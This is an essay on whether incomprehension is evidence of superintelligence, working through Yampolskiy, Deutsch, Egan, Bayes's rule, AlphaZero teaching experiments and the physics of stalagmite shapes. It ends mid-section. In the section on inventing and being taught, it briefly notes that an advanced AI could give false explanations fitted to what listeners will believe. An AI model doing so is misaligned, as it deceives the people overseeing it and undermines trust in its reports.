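# Could something we cannot understand be superintelligent? The argument from incomprehension and the evidence for hidden intelligence

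## What does the argument claim?

The argument from incomprehension is the inference from "we cannot understand this system" to "this system might be superintelligent". It appears in writing about artificial intelligence and extraterrestrial life, and it rests on the idea that a mind far more intelligent than ours would think in ways we could not follow. Most of the dispute is about what our failure to understand something is evidence of. This is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what counts as a good reason to believe something.

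A thought experiment by David Manheim in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a thread of short notes on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the inference. A superhuman composer might break the rules of human music and still move its listeners. A superintelligence, though, might write music with brilliant structure that no human brain can detect, so that it sounds to people like static. Listeners might then have no way to tell whether the music was brilliant or meaningless.

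The piece is hypothetical, and Manheim does not claim that it could exist. He is unsure whether the idea of creative heights beyond the reach of human minds is even coherent. When a commenter objected that people have practical ways to test apparent static for structure, he conceded that the analogy "wasn't a great one" and asked the narrower question of whether there are important domains in which a superintelligence could robustly understand solutions that humans cannot. A listener who hears static and thinks it might be the work of a far superior mind, because they can make nothing of it, is making the argument from incomprehension. Manheim asks only whether such a work is possible.

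### The steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to settle the term's meaning, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it does only one thing. The definition leaves open whether humans could understand such an intellect. The claim that they could not is a separate one, although writers often add it so quickly that it looks like part of the concept. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, defines superintelligence much as Bostrom does and in the next sentence describes entities acting "at speeds and scales far beyond our comprehension".

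Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence would be beyond human comprehension.
2. This system is beyond human comprehension.
3. A system with a feature that we would expect of a superintelligence might be one.
4. Therefore this system might be superintelligent.

Premise 1 has serious defenders. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that an advanced AI would make some decisions for which no explanation is both fully accurate and understandable to humans. Rost (2026) is more guarded in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He says that if a superintelligent system held political authority, its reasoning may be inaccessible to the citizens under it. He lists this prospect among the problems that better institutions could not fix and that would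 need new political theory.

Yampolskiy and Rost infer incomprehension from superintelligence, but the listener with the static has to make the reverse inference. All whales live in water, but it does not follow that a goldfish is a whale. Inferring superintelligence from premises 1 and 2 alone is the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent.

Premise 3 is there to repair the gap. It does so by weakening the conclusion from "is" to "might be", which means that the worth of the whole argument now hangs on one small word. (Critics aim at premise 3 too: their reply, in a reconstruction that belongs to no particular critic, is that it would also admit ants and stalagmites.)

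### Three things "might" can mean

The conclusion can be read in three ways. The weakest reading is that the system could be superintelligent, meaning only that no contradiction follows from supposing it is. A stronger reading is that this possibility deserves some of our time, money or caution. The strongest is that the system is likely to be superintelligent.

If "might" means only "without contradiction", the possibility claim is almost trivial. In this sense there might be a brilliant composer behind static, but there might also be a brilliant mind behind a thermostat, since anyone who thinks they understand thermostats could be mistaken. The claim therefore doesn't need premises 1 and 2, and the listener could have reached it without hearing the music.

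The attention claim is harder to support. Someone who smells gas should call the gas company even if the chance of a leak is one in a hundred, because an explosion is very bad and a call takes little effort. Large stakes can make up for a small probability, and the stakes with a superintelligence would certainly be large. But the calculation still needs at least a rough probability to multiply the stakes by. The absence of a contradiction doesn't provide one, because it is equally consistent with a chance of one in a hundred and one in a trillion.

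"Might" can mean only that nothing rules a claim out, or it can mean that there is some reason to believe it. Someone who hasn't read a proof can say that it might contain an error, since any proof might. When a referee who doubts line 40 says the same thing, it is a reason to hold back publication. A speaker can establish the first kind of "might" and leave the audience believing the second, without anyone being dishonest.

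One published example of this slide comes from the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf. In *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?* (Nautilus, 2016), he speculated that life elsewhere might have advanced so far that we would take it for physics. One of his examples is dark matter, the unseen stuff that makes up about 27 per cent of the mass-energy of the universe. He suggests that advanced life might have moved into it, or that some living state might push ordinary matter around and produce the effects that astronomers attribute to dark matter. He notes that physicists have neither identified the particles nor found a compelling alternative to the known laws, and asks whether an explanation in terms of life would be "any less plausible than a failure of established laws".

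That is a question about comparative probability. Everything before it had shown, at most, that the idea is not absurd.

Scharf had called the idea "not entirely unreasonable". A month later, in Nautilus' *Will Alien Life Be Recognizable?* (2016), he candidly explained that this meant "almost certainly, but not quite, impossible". By then, a tabloid had presented the idea to its readers as a finding, announcing a "radical new theory" that the universe is a giant alien.

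Something similar seems to have happened to two remarks by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. In *Cosmic man*, a 2010 interview in Prospect, he is asked about the limits of science and says that a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory and that some aspects of reality may likewise be beyond human brains. Much later, discussing the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, he says that aliens "could be staring us in the face" without our recognising them. The newspaper version, which The Daily Grail reproduced, puts the chimpanzee comparison immediately after the suspicion that there is intelligence in forms we cannot conceive. Rees may have said it both ways, but the joined version makes a limit on our understanding read like a hint that extraterrestrial intelligence exists.

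### Four kinds of incomprehension

"Beyond comprehension" is as ambiguous as "might". A person can fail to understand a system in at least four ways, none of which implies the others.

*Not predicting its actions.* In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a friend driving him to the airport. He cannot predict the turns, but he is very confident that the car will end up at the airport because he knows where the friend is trying to go. Unpredictable steps alone don't show intelligence, though. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, observed that the same pattern holds for a fair coin, which is presumably not an intelligent optimiser. Nobody can predict single tosses, but anybody can predict that a long run will come out close to half heads.

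We may fail to understand something because we don't know its goals, even if we can predict its actions perfectly. If a stranger walks the same loop of streets at seven every morning, the neighbours can predict the walk to the minute and may still have no idea what it is for.

One way to fail to understand a system is to be unable to follow its reasons. The standard example comes from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. They knew the goal was to win but could not see how this move served it. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that humans can check that such a strategy succeeded but can never follow how it did. Manheim doubts that the move shows so much, since it may only have been a new style that players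 can learn. Sometimes there is also little reasoning to follow. A commenter in his thread brought up chess endgame databases, which play out a forced mate in fifty moves because an exhaustive search has shown the line to be optimal. There is probably no explanation of why a given move is right that is shorter than the whole tree of possible games.

*Not knowing its mechanism.* People recognise faces without being able to say how they do it. Even when a mechanism can be fully inspected, the reasons for its output can remain unclear. Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. The bank could print every weight, but the printout, though exact, would be useless to the applicant. If the bank named only the two most important facts, the applicant would understand the explanation, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

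| Case | Can we predict the actions? | Do we know the goal? | Can we follow the reasons? | Do we know the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend driving to the airport | Not the turns | Yes | Yes | Hardly (it is a brain) |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | No | Yes | Not at first | In outline |
| Fair coin | Not single tosses | It has none | It has none | Yes |
| Music like static | No | No | No | No |

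Yampolskiy's two terms both concern the reasons for a system's decisions. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that no explanation of certain decisions is both fully accurate and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of them. He distinguishes both from unpredictability in a footnote.

The argument works only if premises 1 and 2 use the word in the same sense, and often they do not. The case for premise 1 is mostly that a superior mind would have reasons for its decisions that we could not grasp. The examples offered for premise 2 are mostly things whose mechanism we do not know. Nobody knows what dark matter consists of, for example, but that is a gap in physics rather than a failure to follow a mind's reasons.

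If the defender means "reasons" throughout, premise 2 becomes the claim that the static, or the dark matter, has reasons that escape us, which assumes the mind that the argument was meant to make credible. If the defender means "mechanism" throughout, premise 2 is easy to establish, but many mindless things have mechanisms that nobody has worked out, so sharing this feature with a superintelligence is only weak evidence of intelligence. The argument looks better than it is partly because a reader can switch from one sense to the other partway through. It is strongest for a system like AlphaGo, which plainly pursues a goal and does well at it, but in that case most of the evidence for intelligence comes from the system's success.

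### What evidence would have to do

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. An unfalsifiable claim is compatible with every possible observation. Popper held that such claims are not science, but he did not hold that they are false or meaningless. An unfalsifiable claim may be true, but nobody could find out by looking. The possibility claim is unfalsifiable because no recording of the static, however long, could make the idea of a hidden composer self-contradictory.

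Readers objected that Scharf's idea was untestable, and he replied in the follow-up that life embedded in physics might be detectable through malfunctions or mutations, or through constants of nature that vary from place to place. This is a fair start, but the test is one-sided. Varying constants would support the idea, but steady ones would not refute it, since the aliens might be keeping them steady.

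In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) makes more progress on a similar question, whether apes, whales or octopuses could have a science equal to ours that we are too limited to perceive. He says no, because human science has visibly remade the planet and another species with as much science would have done the same. This makes the hypothesis testable by tying the hidden science to visible effects. But he then asks whether whales might have the science and lack the hands to use it. If the hypothesis allows for that, the absence of visible effects no longer counts against it.

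Few claims about hidden minds will meet anything as decisive as a black swan, so it helps to have a rule for evidence that merely tilts the scales. Bayes's rule, in its odds form, is that rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Yudkowsky told the science writer John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that a well-calibrated 99 per cent belief, even about whether the supermarket has milk, must come from some combination of good priors and strong evidence.

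Suppose the shop has milk on nine evenings out of ten, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. On the way there, you pass a shopper carrying a carton of milk. When the shop has milk, 22 in 100 shoppers carry some; when it has run out, 2 in 100 do, having bought it elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is 22 ÷ 2 = 11, so the posterior odds are 99 to 1, and you can be 99 per cent sure the shop has milk. In a week when deliveries have failed and the prior odds are only 1 to 9, seeing the same shopper raises the odds to 11 to 9, or 55 per cent. If you notice only that the shop's lights are on, which is equally probable whether or not it has milk, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

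The argument from incomprehension treats our bafflement at a system as evidence that it is superintelligent. If we grant premise 1 in full, a superintelligence would be certain to baffle us, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability that a system of this kind that isn't superintelligent would baffle us. If that probability is a half, our bafflement doubles the odds, and a prior of one in a million becomes two in a million. If it is one in a thousand, the same prior rises to about one in a thousand, which is high enough to deserve attention. These figures are invented, but they show that incomprehension can be real evidence. Its strength depends on how often things without great intelligence also baffle us, which is not part of premise 1.

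## Would a superintelligence be beyond our comprehension?

The last calculation assumed premise 1, that a superintelligence would be beyond human comprehension. We have no agreed example of a superintelligence to check this against, so the case for the premise consists of arguments about what a weaker mind can and cannot do with a stronger one. Most of these arguments establish something, but usually less than the premise requires.

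### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that no human can predict exactly what a superintelligence will do, even knowing its final goals. It is a proof by contradiction, which starts from the opposite of the conclusion and derives an impossibility:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions, by working out what the superintelligence would do and doing it.
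3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can predict all the decisions.

Chess makes it plausible that you can't always predict what someone smarter than you will do. If you could always predict the world champion's next move, you could play it yourself and be just as good. Writers on AI safety call the general idea Vinge's Principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. He wrote that science-fiction authors felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what would follow superhuman machines.

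The proof shows only that nobody could predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions, which would be true even if someone failed to predict just one in a million. Yampolskiy accepts this, since he allows that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

Line 3 also needs to be restricted to people who work out their predictions in their own heads. Suppose you own a second copy of a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position. You could predict the first copy's every move by running the second, and you could beat a grandmaster with those moves, but you would know no more chess than before. With this restriction, the proof seems sound.

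The proof still leaves much that we can know about a superintelligence. The builders of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew it would try to win even though they could not predict its next move. Bostrom went further in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, arguing that if we knew the values of whoever builds a superintelligence, we could predict roughly what the world would look like afterwards, because the superintelligence would have the power to arrange matters to suit those values. Physics also limits what any agent can do, so even a superintelligence should not be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. The proof also doesn't prevent us from recognising ability once we see its results, as Kasparov presumably did.

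People can fail to predict something and still understand an explanation of it afterwards. Someone who doesn't guess the murderer in a detective novel can usually follow the solution in the last chapter.

### Weaker machines and richer languages

Yampolskiy argues that we could not follow the explanation either, using an analogy with automata, the simple abstract machines of computer science. A language here is a set of strings of symbols, and a machine recognises a language if it can determine whether any given string belongs to it. Some machines can recognise languages that weaker ones cannot.

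A finite automaton, the weakest machine in the series, cannot recognize the language of strings in which some number of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. Its only memory is a fixed number of internal states. Suppose it has ten. There are eleven possible cases if it reads between zero and ten opening brackets, so two of them must leave it in the same state. If those two are four brackets and seven, the automaton must give the same answer for both when four closing brackets follow, even though only the first string balances. An automaton with more states can handle longer strings, but the same argument shows that it will still get some wrong.

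A pushdown automaton can solve this problem because it also has a stack, which is like a pile of notes where only the top one can be read. But it fails on richer languages that need stronger automata, and this hierarchy continues up to the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Yampolskiy suggests that we are like a weaker automaton compared with a superintelligence, and would similarly fail to understand some of its explanations.

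The finite automaton fails for lack of memory, but people can extend their memory with paper. A finite automaton with an unlimited tape on which it can write, erase and move back and forth is a Turing machine. A superintelligence would have to fit into a finite amount of matter, so strictly speaking it would be a finite automaton too, though an enormous one. Yampolskiy expects people to fail in practice, but he allows that with unlimited time they would, in theory, belong to the same class of machine as the superintelligence. The remaining difference is size. He compares the seven or so items that a person can hold in short-term memory with the trillion that a machine might hold. That gap might well be decisive, but the theorem about automata no longer shows that it is.

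Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, that some possible minds have vastly more, and that no human could therefore fully understand them. This argument depends on the word "fully". A litre of air has more possible arrangements of its molecules than anyone could store, but a student can still calculate its pressure from a one-line formula. Nobody fully understands their own brother in this sense either. If comprehension means complete understanding of a completely accurate explanation, as he defines it, premise 1 is probably true, but the same is true of so much else that the premise tells us little about superintelligence.

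Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given formal system. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But a superintelligence that reasons within the system cannot prove such a truth either, so it is hard to see how that truth could have been its reason for acting. Yampolskiy does not claim that the translation preserves meaning.

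### Thoughts we could not have

A paramecium, a single-celled creature that steers by chemical gradients, cannot understand our answers to questions about physics, the questions themselves, or even the idea of asking a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding physical reality requires cognitive constructs, as basic as questions and answers, that we can never imagine.

He means things that some mind could know but that we could not even notice we were missing. The number of cells in a particular dinosaur doesn't qualify, because we can easily conceive of the number even though nobody will ever know it. Gödel's limits don't qualify either, because we can state and prove them.

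One of Wolpert's arguments that we cannot grasp reality in full uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the probability that the next will have it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Every other species that has lived on Earth lacks the abilities needed to grasp reality in full. With a billion such species, the rule makes it all but certain that we lack them too. Wolpert calls this "admittedly crude", and I agree, because the rule assumes that we belong to the same population as the other species. We may not, since we are the only species known to have produced any science.

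He has a better argument, based on the form of mathematics. Every proof anyone has written down is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and human speech has the same form. Perhaps reality happens to fit that form, or perhaps we notice only the parts of it that do.

Wolpert sees that this resembles the platitude that you can't prove a negative, and he compares it to the claim that ghosts exist. In its defence, he lists several ways to investigate it. We might build a computer more powerful than any Turing machine or extend our brains with implants. We might also learn to talk to whales, consult an extraterrestrial civilisation, or ask our descendants, whether these are engineered organisms or AI systems.

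Most of these routes amount to asking somebody cleverer, and we would then have to decide whether to believe the answer. We could still find evidence, much as a colour-blind man can establish that his friends see a difference he cannot. He marks the insides of two socks that look identical to him, shuffles them behind his back, and asks which is the red one. If his friends are right fifty times running, he knows the difference exists, though he still can't see it. We would be in his position if our successors used a construct we cannot conceive of to make predictions we could check. We would learn much less from a negative result, because Wolpert grants that we can never rule such constructs out.

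### Patience and a very large notebook

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan thinks that humans have already crossed the threshold that matters for comprehension. In Blackford's *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he starts from Turing completeness. A Turing-complete computer can, with enough time and memory, carry out any calculation that any other computer can. Egan says his 1988 Amiga could do everything his 2008 iMac did, except respond to events in real time, if he were patient enough to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are similar. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster and know more, but with "enough patience, and a very large notebook" we could understand whatever they told us. In *Aurealis interview 2009* (2010), another part of the same conversation, he says that "advanced" science mostly consists of fairly simple manipulation of unfamiliar ideas, and that many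 card games have more complicated rules.

Readers of the philosopher Russell Blackford's blog soon objected. One pointed out that an unlimited ability to understand the physicist Edward Witten's thoughts was of little use to someone with limited time, and that two chess programs on identical hardware can differ by 400 rating points, so the stronger one would score about ten of every eleven points. Another thought that understanding a complicated relationship requires holding many parts of it in mind at once, which a notebook doesn't help with, and a third said that earthworms have neurons too.

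The essayist Gwern objected to the word "we". He replied that even if a human had the millions or billions of years needed to emulate a superintelligence step by step, what understands would not be the human "but the Chinese room". In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Gwern is willing to attribute understanding to the whole system of man, rules and paper, but not to the man.

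This is surely right about emulation. A clerk could do all the arithmetic for a weather forecast by hand without knowing that a storm was coming. Understanding something takes more than reproducing it. You also need to be able, for instance, to say what would change if one part were different, or to notice a mistake. Turing completeness guarantees none of this. Gwern's point also explains why the owner of the second chess program was no better at chess. But Egan was imagining aliens who *tell* us things, and a pupil can learn from a good teacher without simulating the teacher's brain.

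*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) distinguishes representational access from imaginative understanding. We have representational access to something if we can form an accurate theory of it, and imaginative understanding if we can also grasp the theory intuitively. Mathematicians can count the edges of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, and derive its symmetries, but probably can't picture one. Physicists predict quantum phenomena with extreme accuracy and still find them bewildering. Egan's notebook could provide a lot of representational access, but Gwern denies that it would provide imaginative understanding.

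Boudry and his co-authors think that even the second kind of limit would make progress slower and more expensive without ever stopping it. Quantum physicists do develop a feel for their subject, partly through metaphors that build on earlier metaphors. Boudry and his co-authors also imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans, having evolved among medium-sized objects at low speeds, would never understand curved space-time. The report would have been wrong, even though our brains have hardly changed since.

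The story is a good argument against premature pessimism, but it is incomplete evidence about superintelligence. Humans invented every theory in the history of science, so it is no surprise that humans could understand them, and a theory beyond our understanding would not appear in that history.

### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the boldest claim on this side, that people are universal explainers who can in principle understand anything that any mind can explain. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that our brains are Turing-complete, so their hardware limits us only in speed and memory, and we can extend both with whatever technology the superior beings use. He says special hardware for thoughts we can't have would make no difference, because it could only be another computer,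 and we could attach an equivalent to ourselves.

That argument covers hardware. On software, Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that being universal means "We can get to any idea" and then criticise it. Egan's argument also needs this step. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user DragonGod, people pointed out that an ant's brain may well be Turing-complete too. The reply was that universal learning is a property of software, and that ants lack it. That may be right, but then the conclusion depends on a theory of what human software can do, which nobody has, rather than on the well-understood mathematics of Turing machines.

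In one literacy survey, over a fifth of American adults could not perform tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that hardware could not be holding back so many people. He said they lack the cultural background or the wish to acquire it, and compared them to a colleague who says he would like to speak Mandarin but never wants it enough to learn. Patel then brought up identical twins who grow up in different families and still have very similar IQs. Deutsch said that some unknown factor in how parents treat them might be responsible.

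He could be right, but answers like these make it hard to say what would count against universality, because he can attribute any failure to understand something to software or motivation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked at what IQ people become universal learners. Is it 70, 80 or 90? If there is a sharp line, somebody should be able to say roughly where it is. Otherwise, universality comes in degrees, and some other mind might have more of it than we do.

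More importantly, Deutsch also concedes that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. In that sense, apes can understand quantum theory. But when Rees said that some of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee, he was talking about chimpanzees as they are. If "humans could understand it" includes humans with new hardware and rewritten software, Deutsch's claim and premise 1 may both be true, because premise 1 is about people as they are now.

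### Inventing and being taught

For people as they are, learning an idea is much easier than coming up with it. Yampolskiy agrees that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, but adds that both might take more than any human has.

A commenter in Manheim's thread used the example of a nuclear bomb. You could explain how the bomb works to someone from the sixteenth century, after guns but before Newton. The explanation would not help sixteenth-century Britain in a war against the modern United States, but it suggests that people can be taught to understand an invention that comes as a complete surprise to them.

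A bright gunner could probably learn the outline of how a nuclear bomb works in an afternoon. Certain heavy atoms split when a tiny particle hits them, and each one that splits throws out more such particles, which split more atoms. If every split causes two more, eighty doublings turn one split atom into about 10²⁴, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. The arithmetic would be familiar from the story of the chessboard and the doubling grains of wheat, which was already centuries old. Designing a working bomb would first take years of mathematics and physics, and even then the gunner would be one member of a very large team.

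Another commenter in the thread objected that the average person of the time was illiterate and could perhaps add single-digit numbers, so the example works only with a well-chosen pupil. The commenter who proposed the example agreed that a day's visit to a nuclear facility would not be enough and that the pupil would need textbooks that broke down each concept. He also allowed that we might not be able to understand the year 2500 the way someone from 1500 could understand 2000, because progress may speed up.

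A more serious objection was that the example assumes what it is meant to show, because humans invented the bomb and can state the purpose of its parts. A cure for ageing designed by a superintelligence might look like a random list of interventions that happens to work. As with the chess endgame databases, there might be no explanation shorter than the full calculation, and no number of textbooks would help us understand it. We don't know whether important problems tend to have solutions of this kind, and we can't find out from history, for the same reason that we couldn't use history to vindicate the optimism about physics.

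Knowledge that no human invented would help here. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for it in AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts, representing each as a direction in the network's space of activity. They kept the concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples, then tried to teach these to four grandmasters. Each player solved puzzles that called for the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then faced new puzzles on the same concepts.

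All four players scored higher on the second set, rising from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. They called some of the ideas "clever" and one "not natural", and the concepts often went against ordinary chess principles. In one line, White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, and then continues developing the other pieces.

The numbers are small. The last player's gain was one extra puzzle out of sixteen, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may be due to easier puzzles. On another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards. The researchers had also filtered out whatever they could not teach to a second AI, so the experiment can't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. It does make it plausible that very good human players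 who study examples can learn some things no human had come up with.

Unlike AlphaZero, a superintelligence might have a say in whether anyone learns from it. A commenter in Manheim's thread remarked that the AI has to want to explain things in simple terms. If it does, we may be much less baffled than premise 1 predicts. Even if it doesn't, we may not be baffled, because, as Yampolskiy points out, an advanced AI could offer false explanations fitted to what its listeners can believe. Both possibilities lower the probability that a superintelligence would baffle us, which the earlier calculation set at 1, and reduce the likelihood ratio in proportion.

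## What do the ants and the stalagmites show?

The ants and stalagmites belong to a reductio, a reply that accepts a principle, derives something absurd from it, and rejects the principle for that reason. Its target is premise 3, which lets us go from "this has a feature we would expect of a superintelligence" to "this might be one". Written out, the reply is:

1. Suppose that anything we cannot understand might be superintelligent.
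2. We do not fully understand ants or stalagmites.
3. Then ants and stalagmites might be superintelligent.
4. That is absurd.
5. So it is false that anything we cannot understand might be superintelligent.

On the weakest reading of "might", line 3 is as true and as trivial as it was for thermostats, so line 4 fails. The reductio works against the two stronger readings, on which our failure to understand a stalagmite would be a reason to spend money on the matter, or to think that the stalagmite probably outthinks us. Almost nobody believes either of those things. (Someone could accept line 3 anyway and hold that nature is full of alien minds, but the argument from incomprehension was supposed to pick out special cases.)

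### The converse, in numbers

Premise 1 does not imply its converse, "incomprehensible things are superintelligent", just as the fact that whales live in water does not imply that a goldfish is a whale. The mistake is easier to make with probabilities, where people confuse the chance that a superintelligence would baffle us with the chance that a baffling thing is a superintelligence. The first can be 100 per cent while the second is almost zero.

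Suppose there are a billion systems of all kinds, and one in a million, or 1,000, are superintelligent. Suppose also that premise 1 is true, so all 1,000 baffle us, and that half of the other systems do too. That adds 499,999,500 baffling systems that are not superintelligent. The chance that a randomly chosen baffling system is superintelligent is then 1,000 in 500,000,500, or about two in a million. This is the same doubling that Bayes's rule gave earlier with a likelihood ratio of 2. The chance remains tiny because so many of the baffling systems are ordinary ones.

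Bafflement alone would bring the odds to even only if ordinary systems baffled us about once in a million cases. Ordinary systems, such as old boilers, baffle us more often than that.

Understanding a system is stronger evidence against its being superintelligent than failing to understand it is evidence for it. If premise 1 were true without exception, we could rule out any system we fully understood. But a superintelligence might explain itself well, so suppose that only nine in ten superintelligences would baffle us, compared with half of other systems. Failing to understand a system then multiplies the odds that it is superintelligent by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, while understanding it multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2.

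### How a stalagmite grows

The stalagmite is a better example than it looks, because until recently nobody could say exactly why stalagmites have the shapes they do, although the chemistry was understood. *Shapes of ideal stalagmites* (Szymczak, Ladd and colleagues, 2025) describes how water seeping through soil absorbs carbon dioxide, becomes more acidic, and dissolves limestone on its way down. The air in the cave contains less carbon dioxide than the air in the soil, so the gas escapes from the water, as it does from an opened bottle of fizzy water. The water can then no longer hold all its dissolved calcium carbonate, and some of it settles out as calcite, a solid mineral.

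Each drop from the ceiling joins a thin film of water that drains slowly over the stone. This makes the stalagmite grow upward by between 1 and 1,000 micrometres a year, according to *Discrete inflow and drainage dynamics of a thin film over a stalagmite* (2025). At those rates, it takes between a thousand and a million years to reach a metre.

In the 1960s a researcher named Franke proposed that a stalagmite grows fastest where the water has the most surplus calcium, and that under constant conditions it would settle into an ideal shape and keep that shape as it grew upwards. Computer simulations later supported this, but nobody had a formula for the shape until Szymczak and colleagues found one.

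The reasoning behind it is quite intuitive. If a stalagmite keeps its shape as it rises, every part of its surface must gain height at the same speed. But the water loses calcium as it flows outwards, so it leaves a thinner coat near the edge than at the centre. What rescues the edge is its slope: a coat of a given thickness adds more height on a steep surface than on a level one (on a slope of angle θ, a coat of thickness *d* adds *d*/cos θ). The surface therefore has to get steeper away from the centre, by just enough to make up for the missing calcium. That gives

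cos θ = Da × (1 − *r*²/*R*²)

where θ is the slope at a distance *r* from the central axis and *R* is the radius of the stone. Da, the Damköhler number, compares how quickly calcite can settle out over the base of the stalagmite with how quickly water arrives.

At the outer edge, *r* equals *R*, so cos θ is zero and the sides are vertical. At the centre, cos θ equals Da. If Da is 1, the very top is level and the stalagmite is a column with a rounded cap. If Da is a half, the surface slopes at 60 degrees at the tip, which makes a pointed cone. If Da is more than 1, the equation has no solution near the axis, because no angle has a cosine above 1, and Szymczak and colleagues fill that region with a flat cap.

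That has a physical basis, although it sounds ad hoc. Drops that fall a long way land in different places and splash widely, so they wet a disc instead of a point. In Postojna Cave in Slovenia, most of the short stalagmites, which are furthest from the ceiling, have flat tops, and the taller ones are rounded.

Szymczak and colleagues then took X-ray scans of three broken stalagmites from Postojna and laid their curves over the outlines. Two were columns, with radii of about 7 and 12 centimetres, and for these the radius was the only number they could adjust. The third had a flat top, so they also fitted the width of the flat part. All three curves follow the stone closely. Three is a small sample, and they compared the shapes by overlaying outlines, but adjusting a column's radius changes only the curve's size, not its form, so the agreement was far from guaranteed. They can also use the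 same equation to estimate the drip rate from the stone. The 7-centimetre column should have formed under about one drop every 50 seconds.

I find another of their tests more persuasive, because it concerns something other than shape. Calcite contains a lighter and a heavier form of carbon, and the proportion of the two changes as the water deposits more calcite. On their theory, this proportion should stay constant across a flat top and start to change only beyond it. Measurements from a large flat-topped stalagmite in a Serbian cave show this pattern, with the change starting about 9 centimetres from the centre. The researchers had to assume some of the cave's conditions, but the constant proportion across the flat top doesn't depend on those assumptions.

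The theory describes an idealised stalagmite, with a steady drip and a symmetrical shape, and it fails when the drip is so slow that the water no longer forms a continuous film. For cones, the amount of carbon dioxide the water has lost by the time it lands may determine the value of Da, but this is still a hypothesis.

### What would a hidden mind add?

Suppose someone proposes that a mind shapes the stalagmite. This mind either makes the stone grow just as dripping water alone would, or sometimes makes it grow differently. In the first case, the outline is equally probable with or without the mind, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outline is no evidence for the mind. In the second case, we should find departures from the curve that bad drips, draughts and so on don't explain, and the scans show no sign of any.

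A sufficient mechanism removes the puzzle that was supposed to be evidence of a mind, though it doesn't disprove a mind that sits in the stone and does nothing. Not knowing what shaped the stalagmite had at best doubled the tiny probability that it has a mind, and the explanation reverses that increase. An idle mind is also an extra claim, so "water and chemistry made this, and it has a mind" can never be more probable than "water and chemistry made this", because it could also be wrong about the mind.

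Szymczak and colleagues published their formula in October 2025. Anyone who treats incomprehension as a serious sign of superintelligence should have thought stalagmites noticeably more likely to be superintelligent that September than in November.

The theory leaves out the cones, and what it lacks there is an account of how quickly water loses gas, which chemists know how to investigate. A defender could still place the mind in the cones, but it would be odd if the thinking happened in a gap of that kind.

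We have a separate reason to think stalagmites are mindless. Every mind we know of stores information and uses it to decide what to do. A stalagmite stores information, because its layers preserve a chemical record of past climates that geologists read much like tree rings, but no known part of the stone uses this record to decide anything. Earlier layers affect later ones by providing the surface on which the next drop lands, and the equation already includes the slope of that surface. The prior probability that a stalagmite has a mind therefore stays very low, whether or not anyone can explain its shape.

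### What the ants can do

Ants are a different kind of counterexample, because they are intelligent. They find short routes, navigate across deserts and move objects that no single ant could shift. Researchers can measure how well ants do these things and where they fail.

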